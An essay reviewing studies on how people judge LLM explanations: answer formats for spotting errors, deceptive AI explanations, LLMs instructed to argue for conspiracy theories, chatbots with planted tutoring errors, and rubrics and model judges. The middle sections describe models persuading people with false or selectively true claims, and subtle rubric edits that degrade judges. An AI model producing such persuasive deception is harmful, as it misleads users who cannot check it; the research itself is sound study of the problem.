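Chatbots often organise their answers into plans and numbered parts. This makes an explanation look orderly and might also make errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested both effects with 50 people recruited in university classes.

The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it got right in all six. They then planted one error in the steps of some solutions, such as a wrong sum or an assumption that contradicted the problem. For this part of the study, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Participants had to pick the step with an error in each solution, if there was one. At the end, they chose the format they liked best.

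In the table, a false alarm means a participant saw an error in a correct solution. The last column shows how often participants picked the right step when the solution had an error.

| Format | Liked best | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
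| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems, although plain steps are better for checking. The claim about preference rests on very few people. Plans received 13 votes, while plain steps and subproblems received 11 each. Participants rated plain steps easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on them, so they did recognise some of that format's advantages.

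The false alarm rates are just as uncertain, because each participant judged only one solution in each format and only some of those solutions were correct. A rate of 7.7% would fit 2 false alarms in 26 judgements, and 20.8% would fit 5 in 24, so the difference between the best and worst formats could easily be chance. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of the errors is less likely to be chance, even with so few judgements.

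More participants chose subproblems than any other format as the best for locating errors (13 of 50) and for evaluating an answer critically (16 of 50), and they were partly right. Participants located 90.5% of the errors in that format, nearly as many as in plain steps, but Lim and colleagues point out that it had the highest false alarm rate. A reader who mostly wants to avoid missing an error could reasonably choose it and accept some false alarms.

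The plan format is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Participants chose it most often for reliability and for confidence in a decision, but they located barely more than half of its errors. This is possibly because a plan can be sensible even when the calculation that follows contains a mistake, and a reader who agrees with the plan may read the calculation less carefully.

All these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants knew there might be errors and saw the same problem six times. Someone who has just read a correct solution can more easily notice that the next one gives a different number.

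### Does the truth have an advantage?

Readers might not need good cues if true explanations were naturally more convincing. True claims usually have more evidence behind them, and someone defending a false one has to invent facts that fit together. But a writer who doesn't have to stick to the truth can choose whatever sounds best.

Danry and colleagues tested this with 589 people, who rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and people could change their rating. One group saw only this verdict, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, now a very old model. An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict.

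A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased the first effect by 0.32 points and the second by 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did.

Danry and colleagues did not preregister that last comparison, and its result may have a simpler explanation than the power of deception. They measured how far people moved from their first rating. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth, but three points away from it. If people's first ratings were often roughly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. Comparing a wrong verdict that has an explanation with a wrong verdict alone avoids this problem, because both push people in the same direction.

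When deceptive explanations called false headlines true, people's belief in the headlines was 0.35 points lower if the explanations were logically invalid than if they were valid. Suppose a false headline claims that a city has banned bicycles. "This is true because the council voted for a ban in March" is a valid explanation because the vote would be a good reason to believe the headline if it had happened. "This is true because the city has many steep hills" is invalid because the hills wouldn't show that there was a ban even if they were real. For true headlines, which the deceptive explanations called false, validity made no significant difference.

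So readers who know nothing about the council can sometimes notice that a reason doesn't support its conclusion, but they can't tell from the text that the vote never happened. Checking the reasoning this way also helps less as models' arguments become more consistent, as they did after the training that Wen and colleagues studied.

Danry and colleagues found little sign that careful or knowledgeable people were safer. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected from deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so some may have been overconfident. Researchers have since begun to study attacks in which someone writes explanations to keep users trusting a wrong answer.

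### Arguments for conspiracy theories

In a much larger study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with an LLM instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

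The four experiments used different models and instructions. The last column shows the share of the model's claims that a fact-checking LLM rated as false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
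| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

About 91% of the theories were false, but arguing against them was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. Among the last three models, Claude Opus 4.6 used the fewest false claims and was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to show a pattern, but participants clearly didn't become harder to persuade as the number of false claims rose.

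The outcome depended much more on which arguments the model would make. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it usually argued against the theory even when asked to argue for it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at arguing against them.

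Two changes contributed to this drop. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory and often argued against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the first change, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that each change accounts for about half.

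The accurate arguments still increased belief in theories that were nearly all false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mislead people with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a reader who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong.

Readers couldn't use their impressions of the model to work out which version was telling the truth. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of its arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for its arguments against them. They also found it more informative and less adversarial when it argued for a theory. In an analysis of all four experiments together, however, the model that argued against the theories got better ratings.

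Some results suggest that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote imaginary social media posts. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, but arguments for it had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

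Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure and told the models which side to take. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake hasn't been told to persuade anyone of it. The study therefore shows how little protection readers have when a model argues for something false, but not how often that happens.

### Learning from experience

People usually judge an adviser partly by how often it has been right before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether this works with LLMs. They wrote 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were so misleading that students in a trial got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

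Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the LLM which answer to defend. In the early conversations, it always defended the correct answer for some participants, always a wrong one for others, and the correct one half the time for a third group.

Participants didn't learn which model to trust from the conversations alone. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

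People relied heavily on the LLM from the first few questions, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed LLMs 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record also helped LLMs more than it helped human advisers. In one conversation, a model that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer.

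Jones and colleagues found that arguments for the right answer were more persuasive than arguments for the wrong one only when the participant was already very confident. When the LLM gave its answer without discussion, right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion, though this is only a correlation. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best.

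The feedback in this experiment was immediate and certain, which is rare outside a classroom. Someone who asks about a clause in their lease may not find out whether the explanation was right until the clause matters, which could take years or never happen. In the meantime, they may take the absence of problems as evidence that the explanation was right.

### Mistakes in lessons

Students are especially likely to need an explanation they can't check, because they are still learning the subject. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li and colleagues in which 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make particular factual errors. Participants could use an online textbook or a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting errors with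 a button under each reply.

On average, a participant had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but scores on the practice problems suggest that many missed the errors. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Participants often checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to notice an error. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because chatbots can sound "very eloquent and confident", as Li puts it. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

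People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. The result for chatbot experience fits with experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which frequent AI users were harder to persuade. But people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, so using chatbots often probably helps only if it doesn't also increase trust.

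*When LLMs Hallucinate* reports an experiment in mathematics tutoring. Learners received either no feedback or LLM feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Both the learners whose feedback was always right and those whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than learners who had no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent more time on the task.

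The learners may have made progress because they realised something was wrong and worked out the mathematics themselves. They did rate the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback. If this explanation is right, the result depends on errors being frequent enough to make people suspicious. Learners whose chatbot is usually right may learn its occasional errors too.

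Li suggests that students should perhaps not use chatbots when they first meet a concept. They could use them later in the course, once they know enough to notice when an answer conflicts with what they have learned.

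## Can a rubric separate good explanations from bad ones?

Readers who judge an explanation by whether it seems to make sense could instead check it against a list of questions. Many teachers mark essays this way, using a rubric that defines each criterion, because two teachers who mark by general impression may reward different things.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues brought this practice to LLM explanations. Researchers often measure a text's quality by having people rate it, but most raters are untrained and must decide for themselves what to look for.

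### Rubrics in science lessons

Science teachers have marked explanations with rubrics for years. The education researchers McNeill and Krajcik wrote a general one that teachers can adapt to different topics. Its three parts are a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that shows why the data count as evidence. Pupils should use several pieces of evidence.

Teachers who use such a rubric can also mark whether the claim is true. A University of Arizona (2025) rubric for a lesson about the Santa Cruz River gives an inaccurate claim the lowest mark, the same as no claim at all. This works because the teacher knows the right answer. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wanted a rubric that would suit many kinds of task, and theirs doesn't check whether the claim is true.

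### Three types and eight qualities

Rubrik is a rubric for explanations of why someone picked one answer from several. It was tested on a collection of explanations called CUBE. Rubrik sorts explanations into three types, and each type after the first includes everything in the one before it.

| Type | What it must contain | Qualities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice and a reason for it | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
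| Justification | The above, plus evidence | The above, plus plausibility |
| Argument | The above, plus emotional language or words that show the writer's attitude | The above, plus stance clarity |

A commentary or justification is meant to help someone understand a decision, while an argument is also meant to persuade. Words that show attitude include hedges such as "presumably" and boosters such as "undeniably".

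The eight qualities have these definitions:

- **Grammaticality:** no errors get in the way of understanding. Small typos are acceptable.
- **Word choice:** the language suits the task, audience and purpose, and the sentences are well formed. Disjointed notes fail.
- **Cohesion:** linking words such as "because" and "therefore" connect the ideas.
- **Conciseness:** no sentence is redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary for understanding the answer.
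- **Appropriateness:** the content is what the audience would expect in that setting.
- **Coherence:** the ideas follow from one another. An explanation fails if it jumps from a pupil's science subjects to a liking for cheese.
- **Plausibility:** the evidence fits human reasoning and general knowledge. "Jack picks the cheese" is a plausible answer if the text mentions that he eats mozzarella in the morning, but not if the only evidence is that the writer is also called Jack and loves cheese.
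- **Stance clarity:** the writer's attitude is unambiguous. It fails if the writer calls an essay clearly weak but also praises its ending as incredibly well written.

Some of these distinctions are very fine. Both examples for cohesion reject an answer because a man is on roller blades and isn't talking to anyone. The one that passes has two sentences linked by "further" and "therefore", while the one that fails has a single sentence with "and" and "so".

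### Marking one explanation

Before marking, evaluators settle what the task is, who the explanation is for and what it is meant to achieve. Then they go through a series of yes/no checks:

1. Does the explanation state the choice and give a reason? If not, it has no type and marking ends.
2. Does it have all six qualities of a commentary? If not, it is a bad commentary and marking ends.
3. Does it give evidence? If not, it is a good commentary.
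4. Is the evidence plausible? If not, it is a bad justification.
5. Does it use emotional language or show the writer's attitude? If not, it is a good justification.
6. Is the writer's stance clear? If so, it is a good argument, and otherwise a bad one.

In one question, someone brings up starving children to get Luke to eat sheep's brains, liver and sprouts, and the task is to name the fallacy. One explanation for choosing option D, "appeal to emotion", is that the speaker appeals to Luke's emotions by making him feel guilty about the children instead of giving him a logical argument.

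This explanation states a choice and gives a reason, so it is at least a commentary. Its grammar is fine and its ideas follow from one another. But it repeats the menu and the starving children from the question, so it fails on conciseness. One failure makes it a bad commentary, so the evaluator never checks for evidence, even though the repeated details could have counted as evidence from the question.

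Galvan-Sosa and colleagues pair the failed explanation with a good commentary that also picks D. The good commentary explains that the reason given to Luke is not valid because it is subjective and has nothing to do with his tastes or any benefit to him. It is shorter but never mentions emotion. That omission matters little to an evaluator who can see the question and options, but a student who wants to know what an appeal to emotion is would learn more from the failed explanation.

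### The test

CUBE consists of explanations for four kinds of multiple-choice question. People and models did about equally well overall, but the tasks varied in difficulty.

| Task | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest continuation of a situation | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Name the logical fallacy in a statement | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Answer a question about a passage from an English exam | 80.8% | 87.4% |
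| Grade a learner's essay as beginner, intermediate or advanced | 55.1% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open-weight models, all old by now, each answered and explained 1,000 questions of each kind. Four research assistants and three professional language examiners answered a smaller set of questions. The research assistants did all four tasks, and the examiners did only the last two. Together, the people and models wrote 26,420 explanations.

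The human writers didn't see the rubric, so they couldn't write to its criteria. In a survey afterwards, some said they had written for researchers or students, and others for a general audience. One was frustrated that nobody had specified the reader.

Two expert evaluators marked 920 of the explanations, 440 written by people and 480 by models. Each of the six models also marked these 920. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues chose GPT-4o as a third rater because its marks matched the experts' best, and had it mark another 4,140 on its own. About a fifth of the collection has marks, but human evaluators read only 3.5% of it.

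GPT-4o answered only the yes/no questions and gave no overall verdict, because models tend to favour their own writing when they judge quality directly. It found its own explanations bad about as rarely as those of other models. This comparison doesn't show how far a model judge can be trusted.

### How far the experts agreed

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues devised their own measure of agreement because the usual ones don't suit types that contain one another. If one expert calls an explanation a commentary and the other calls it an argument, they disagree more than if the second had called it a justification. The measure therefore gives partial credit for the parts that two types share:

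- Commentary and justification: 2 shared parts out of 3, or 67% agreement
- Commentary and argument: 2 shared parts out of 4, or 50% agreement

On this measure, the experts' average agreement about types was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A more detailed version that also counts the eight qualities gave 0.878.

These figures look high, but the paper describes no correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, has one:

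kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because partial credit makes it easy to score well by chance. The table shows how often four of the raters used each label.

| Rater | No type | Commentary | Justification | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 293 | 406 | 221 |
| Second expert | 5 | 264 | 229 | 422 |
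| GPT-4o | 14 | 107 | 685 | 114 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 20 | 894 | 2 |

The second expert found almost twice as many arguments as the first. Given that gap, they must have assigned different types to at least 206 of the 920 explanations (22%).

If the experts had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would still have scored about 0.75. Correcting the 0.86 for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This rough estimate pools all four tasks and assumes that a justification and an argument count as 75% agreement. On the same assumption, a rater who labeled every explanation a justification without reading it would score about 0.81.

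Command R+ nearly did this, and scored 0.831. On the more detailed version it scored 0.866, the highest of any model and close to the experts' 0.878. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues added a second measure that penalises a rater for relying on one label. Command R+ came last on that measure with 0.346, and GPT-4o came first with 0.476, just ahead of Gemma 2 with 0.464. They don't report the two experts' score on the second measure, so the evidence that people apply Rubrik consistently comes from the first, more lenient measure.

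Galvan-Sosa and colleagues used agreement between raters to test whether Rubrik distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Even high agreement would not be enough to show this, because two raters who called every explanation over 50 words bad would agree perfectly. The researchers would also need to compare Rubrik's ratings with another measure of quality, such as whether readers learned more from the explanations it rated highly.

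### What the marks showed

The raters found few bad explanations, and most of those were commentaries. The procedure makes this likely, because raters check six of the eight qualities at the commentary level and stop after any failure.

About 97% of the bad commentaries from the open-weight models, and 99% of those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lacked conciseness, even though the models had instructions not to just paraphrase the question. The most common fault in the bad commentaries people wrote was poor coherence. The research assistants struggled with coherence most, whereas the examiners' bad commentaries failed on grammar.

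Raters without Rubrik may prefer longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from people and models, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.51. Those texts explained recommendations, and the extra words may have added useful detail. Rubrik penalises only words that add nothing. But a repetitive explanation can still be right, so marking it down for repetition doesn't help a reader decide whether to accept the answer.

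Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report that most explanations were justifications, based on the average of all three raters. This result depends heavily on GPT-4o, which labelled 74% of the explanations as justifications. In the two experts' ratings alone, arguments were slightly more common than justifications, at 35%.

Arguments appeared most in essay grading, the hardest and most subjective task, and less in reading comprehension, the easiest. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues suggest that people and models turn to persuasion when a question leaves more room for interpretation. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more arguments than GPT-4o even though their accuracy was similar.

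The type of explanation also varied with whether the answer was right. In three of the tasks, explanations of wrong answers tended to be commentaries, and answers with justifications were the most accurate. This might give readers a cue, since an answer explained without evidence may be a guess.

The pattern reversed for logical fallacies, where models tended to write arguments when they were wrong, although people still wrote commentaries. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues think this may be because a statement can contain more than one fallacy, so a model can make a reasonable case for an answer that counts as wrong. A reader who took a fuller explanation as a sign of a right answer would have done badly on this task. The cue is uncertain even in the other three tasks, because the marks cover only 20 questions per task. The "commentary" label is also ambiguous, since it includes explanations that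 had evidence but failed an earlier check.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Another pair of examples shows what Rubrik can miss. Both explanations seem to answer the same question, about what a woman in a video does next. The good one, a justification, supports option A, that she demonstrates how to make or destroy lipsticks, on the grounds that no other option would involve her mouth and lips. The bad one supports option D, that she sucks on a hookah, and gives a reason for rejecting each of the other options. The raters found part of its evidence implausible, the claim that lipsticks would be an unusual thing to demonstrate because they are hard to make.

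At most one of these answers can be right, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues don't specify which. But if the options are the same, the evidence in the good explanation is false, because nobody can suck on a hookah without using their lips. Readers can check this by looking at option D, without any special knowledge. The bad explanation at least discusses every option, like the ChatGPT-5 explanations that helped people with LSAT questions.

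People and models both got about 30% of the questions wrong, yet the raters found few explanations bad, so many explanations of wrong answers must have passed. If Rubrik passes explanations of wrong answers as often as explanations of right ones, a good mark is no reason to accept an answer. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report how accuracy varied between types of explanation, but not between good and bad ones, so readers can't compare the two pass rates.

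Rubrik's developers deliberately left out correctness, and write that the rubric is not meant to judge whether explanations are true. They had collected 26 qualities from earlier research, including correctness, factuality and usefulness. They dropped some as too vague, such as clarity, and others as too specific, such as fidelity, which concerns a model's internal workings. They kept explanations of wrong answers in the CUBE dataset to compare them with explanations of right ones. They gave model raters the correct answer but told them to ignore whether the writer had chosen it.

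There is a case for scoring an explanation separately from the correctness of its answer. A mathematics teacher may give marks for clear working even if the result is wrong, and someone comparing two models' writing would learn little if the marks mostly reflected which model knew more answers. But the paper's premise is that users can't tell good explanations from bad because the explanations are unreliable, and most of Rubrik's checks don't concern reliability.

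Rubrik also does not assess the reasoning itself, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue that a good explanation generally indicates good reasoning, whereas a poor one may only show that the writer communicated the reasoning badly. Their first claim is doubtful for LLMs, which can write a clear and orderly defence of a wrong answer.

Of the rubric's checks, plausibility comes closest to testing for truth. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that treating plausibility as a mark of a good explanation might encourage deception, so Galvan-Sosa and colleagues applied the check only to the evidence. An evaluator still has to know enough to judge whether the evidence is plausible. The digit-sum explanation of why 91 is not prime states a choice, gives a reason, offers evidence and is concise. A mathematician would find the evidence implausible and mark the explanation bad,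 but a child, who needs the rubric more, might mark it good.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wanted Rubrik to be simple enough for anyone to use, but they designed it for evaluators who grade finished explanations, not for a child. They set the context as formal and academic, with language-technology researchers as the audience. Only two experts and six models tried it. No experiment has compared ordinary readers with and without Rubrik to see whether it helps them reject wrong answers.

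The verdict is also crude, since an explanation with a single redundant sentence is rated as badly as one that is incoherent throughout. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues would like a graded scale, but argue that a valid one would take much more research and that they should test the simplest version first. They also allow other researchers to change the conditions for a good mark. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which concerns explanations of software failures, adds up six yes/no criteria into a score from 0 to 6, so one fault lowers the score by one point. It also points out that software can't check whether an explanation is correct.

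### A rubric that checks the answer

Some newer rubrics include correctness. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), raters score explanations of how a software project's documents relate to each other. They score each explanation out of five for correctness and, separately, out of five for how well the evidence supports it.

*ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what such a check adds. The researchers gave LLMs logs of everything students had clicked on in two educational simulations and asked them to describe the students' learning strategies. In one simulation, 205 trainee pharmacy assistants questioned a virtual patient. In the other, 160 students investigated how much light a chemical solution absorbs. A good strategy in this second simulation is to change one variable at a time, and the LLMs had to judge how closely each student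 had followed it.

The rubric has four yes/no criteria, which apply separately to each verdict on a strategy:

- **Completeness:** the account gives a verdict.
- **Correctness:** the verdict matches the known answer, which comes from rules that earlier researchers wrote for these simulations.
- **Justifiedness:** the student really did what the account mentions, and those actions support the verdict.
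- **Comprehensibility:** the account is grammatical and uses ordinary language instead of action codes.

Two experts tested the rubric on 30 accounts. They agreed perfectly on completeness and comprehensibility, and their average kappa was at least 0.85 for the other two criteria. These figures are corrected for chance, unlike the agreement figures for Rubrik. The experts also had an easier job, because they had the right answers and specific rules for what counted as a justification for each strategy.

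A model judge that broadly agreed with the experts then marked the rest. These are its results for GPT-5 using Radmehr and colleagues' own method, in which the model picks out evidence, analyses it and reaches a verdict in separate steps.

| Criterion | Pharmacy | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% |
| Comprehensible | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | 96.1% | 81.5% |
| Justified | 98.4% | 84.4% |
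| All four | 94.5% | 73.5% |

GPT-5 got full marks for completeness and comprehensibility in both simulations, so everything would have passed a rubric with only those two criteria. With all four criteria, more than a quarter of the chemistry verdicts failed.

Rating justifiedness doesn't make up for a missing correctness check either. Radmehr and colleagues judge the evidence against the model's verdict, so a wrong verdict can count as justified. In the table's chemistry results, 84.4% of verdicts were justified but only 73.5% were both justified and correct, which means 10.9% were justified but wrong. Since 18.5% were wrong in total, about 59% of the wrong verdicts counted as justified, compared with 90% of the right ones. In pharmacy, nearly all of the wrong verdicts counted as justified.

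So a reader who accepted every justified verdict would have caught about four in ten of the errors in chemistry and almost none in pharmacy. In the missed errors, GPT-5 had usually picked real actions that supported its verdict and overlooked others that counted against it. For example, if a student changed one variable at a time in three trials and then two at once in the next five, a model could cite the three good trials and conclude that the student followed the strategy closely.

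Some open-weight models had the opposite problem. In chemistry, a Qwen3 model gave the correct verdict 81% of the time but justified only 51% of its verdicts, often because it had trouble with details such as how many times a student had changed a variable. When Radmehr and colleagues supplied these counts, the share of justified verdicts rose to 83%, while correctness hardly changed. A reader who rejected answers with poor evidence would have discarded many of this model's correct verdicts.

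The correctness check requires already having the right answer. Researchers comparing models on simulations they understand well have it, but a teacher using an LLM to interpret a new simulation would not. The teacher could look up the actions the model cites, but would have to read the rest of the log to find what it left out. Radmehr and colleagues did not test the accounts on teachers. They recommend that software present each account as a judgement for the teacher to examine, show the supporting actions, and help the teacher find evidence the model may have missed.

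## Do high quality scores mean that an explanation is useful?

People mark explanations far more slowly than models generate them, so researchers often use a model judge, an LLM that does the marking. For example, GPT-4o did much of the marking for Rubrik. But an explanation can have every quality the judge scores without helping anyone who reads it.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is an ordinary LLM prompted with an explanation, some criteria and a scale. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) gave three models a question, an expert's reference answer and the explanation to judge. They asked the models to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, comment briefly, and then score the explanation from 1 to 10.

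Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with people's. In *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, Brassard (2025) had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria. The explanations answered everyday questions, such as whether a man with mosquito bites had slept on his couch or gone camping. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the majority's. A correlation of 1 means GPT-4o ranked the explanations exactly as people did, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

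| Criterion | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Contrasts the answer with the alternatives | 0.90 |
| Which answer it supports | 0.84 |
| Overall quality | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 0.75 |
| Amount of new information | 0.71 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.69 |
| Quality of writing | 0.61 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.46 |

The five human raters also disagreed with each other. Their agreement about overall quality was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and it hardly changed (0.62) when Brassard replaced one of them with GPT-4o. By this standard, GPT-4o was about as good a rater as another person.

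That is reassuring only if people's ratings measure the right thing. Brassard also trained a program to predict the overall ratings from the other criteria. The amount of new information accounted for 58% of the program's predictive power, factual accuracy for 20%, and whether the explanation supported the right answer for 2%. Some of these criteria overlap, so the 2% doesn't prove that raters ignored wrong answers, but it suggests that a judge could match their ratings well without paying much attention to whether the answer was right.

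### What else affects a score

Brassard found that model judges were too sensitive to the wording of their prompts. Most did best with a word-for-word copy of the guidelines for human raters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, describes an experiment in which Ding and colleagues made small, natural-looking edits to a rubric. The edits lowered judges' accuracy on the targeted subject by up to 27.9% but did not change the judges' performance on standard benchmarks.

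A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. According to the survey, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark for judges fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written without special care. Models tend to fill their rubrics with surface features such as format and length, and leave out requirements that a person would take for granted.

Judges often favour their own writing too. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which models gave inflated scores when they marked with rubrics they had written, but not when they used rubrics written by people. They argue that a judge's preference for its own work comes from the model, so rewriting the prompt can't remove it. Other biases, such as a preference for scores in a certain position on the scale, come from the prompt, and switching models doesn't remove those.

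A bias toward longer explanations is harder to deal with because people share it. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* found that both people and models tended to prefer longer explanations and gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read. Comparing a model's ratings with human ratings therefore can't expose either bias.

The same experiment tested explanations with no basis in fact. A program recommended films by following links in a database. For example, it might link *Interstellar*, which a user had watched, to *Dark Water* because both are dramas. An LLM turned these links into explanations. In some versions, the researchers gave the LLM neither the links nor the user's viewing history, and it invented a history or a favourite genre.

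The researchers had 14 models and 216 people rate the explanations out of five on qualities such as transparency. People gave their highest average rating, 3.63, to a version in which the LLM received neither the links nor the history. They gave their lowest, 3.12, to the version based only on the real links. The models' averages for these two versions were 3.55 and 2.61.

Length may explain much of this gap, since the explanations based on the real links averaged only one sentence. Participants were also rating recommendations for someone else, so they had little chance of noticing an invented preference. A real user might notice at once if an explanation wrongly said they like horror films, but a model judge would need information about the user's tastes to catch the error.

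### Electricity forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a kind of explanation that model judges rate highly also helps readers make decisions. They used a program that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A standard method called SHAP divides each forecast into contributions from these inputs. In one forecast for November, the time of year added 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the household's use six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5.

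GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these numbers into short lists of bullet points for people with no knowledge of statistics. In an earlier study by the same group, such explanations had scored 4.29 out of 5 on average when GPT-4o wrote them and 4.66 when DeepSeek-R1 did. The same two models then played the part of readers who knew only the basics of statistics. They made 2,730 judgements in five tasks:

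1. Estimate how far off a forecast is, by picking one of four ranges.
2. Do the same, but sometimes with an explanation of a different week's forecast.
3. Predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most influential inputs changed.
4. Study five earlier weeks, with or without explanations, and then estimate the error for a new week that has no explanation.
5. Decide whether a forecast is reliable, when some forecasts are based on absurd inputs.

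In the comparisons below, the readers without an explanation still saw the SHAP numbers that it described.

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Estimate the error, with a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (another week's explanation: 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict the effect of a change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Learn from earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
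| 5. Reliable forecasts | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Unreliable forecasts | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in the first four tasks. They may still have helped, because a study of this size could easily miss a benefit of several points, and accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in three of the four.

The first two tasks may also have been close to impossible. In 29 of the 60 weeks, the forecast was off by 5–15%, so a reader who always picked that range would have been right 48.3% of the time. The models never did that well, with or without an explanation. If it's impossible to tell from the inputs how far off a forecast is, no explanation of those inputs can help.

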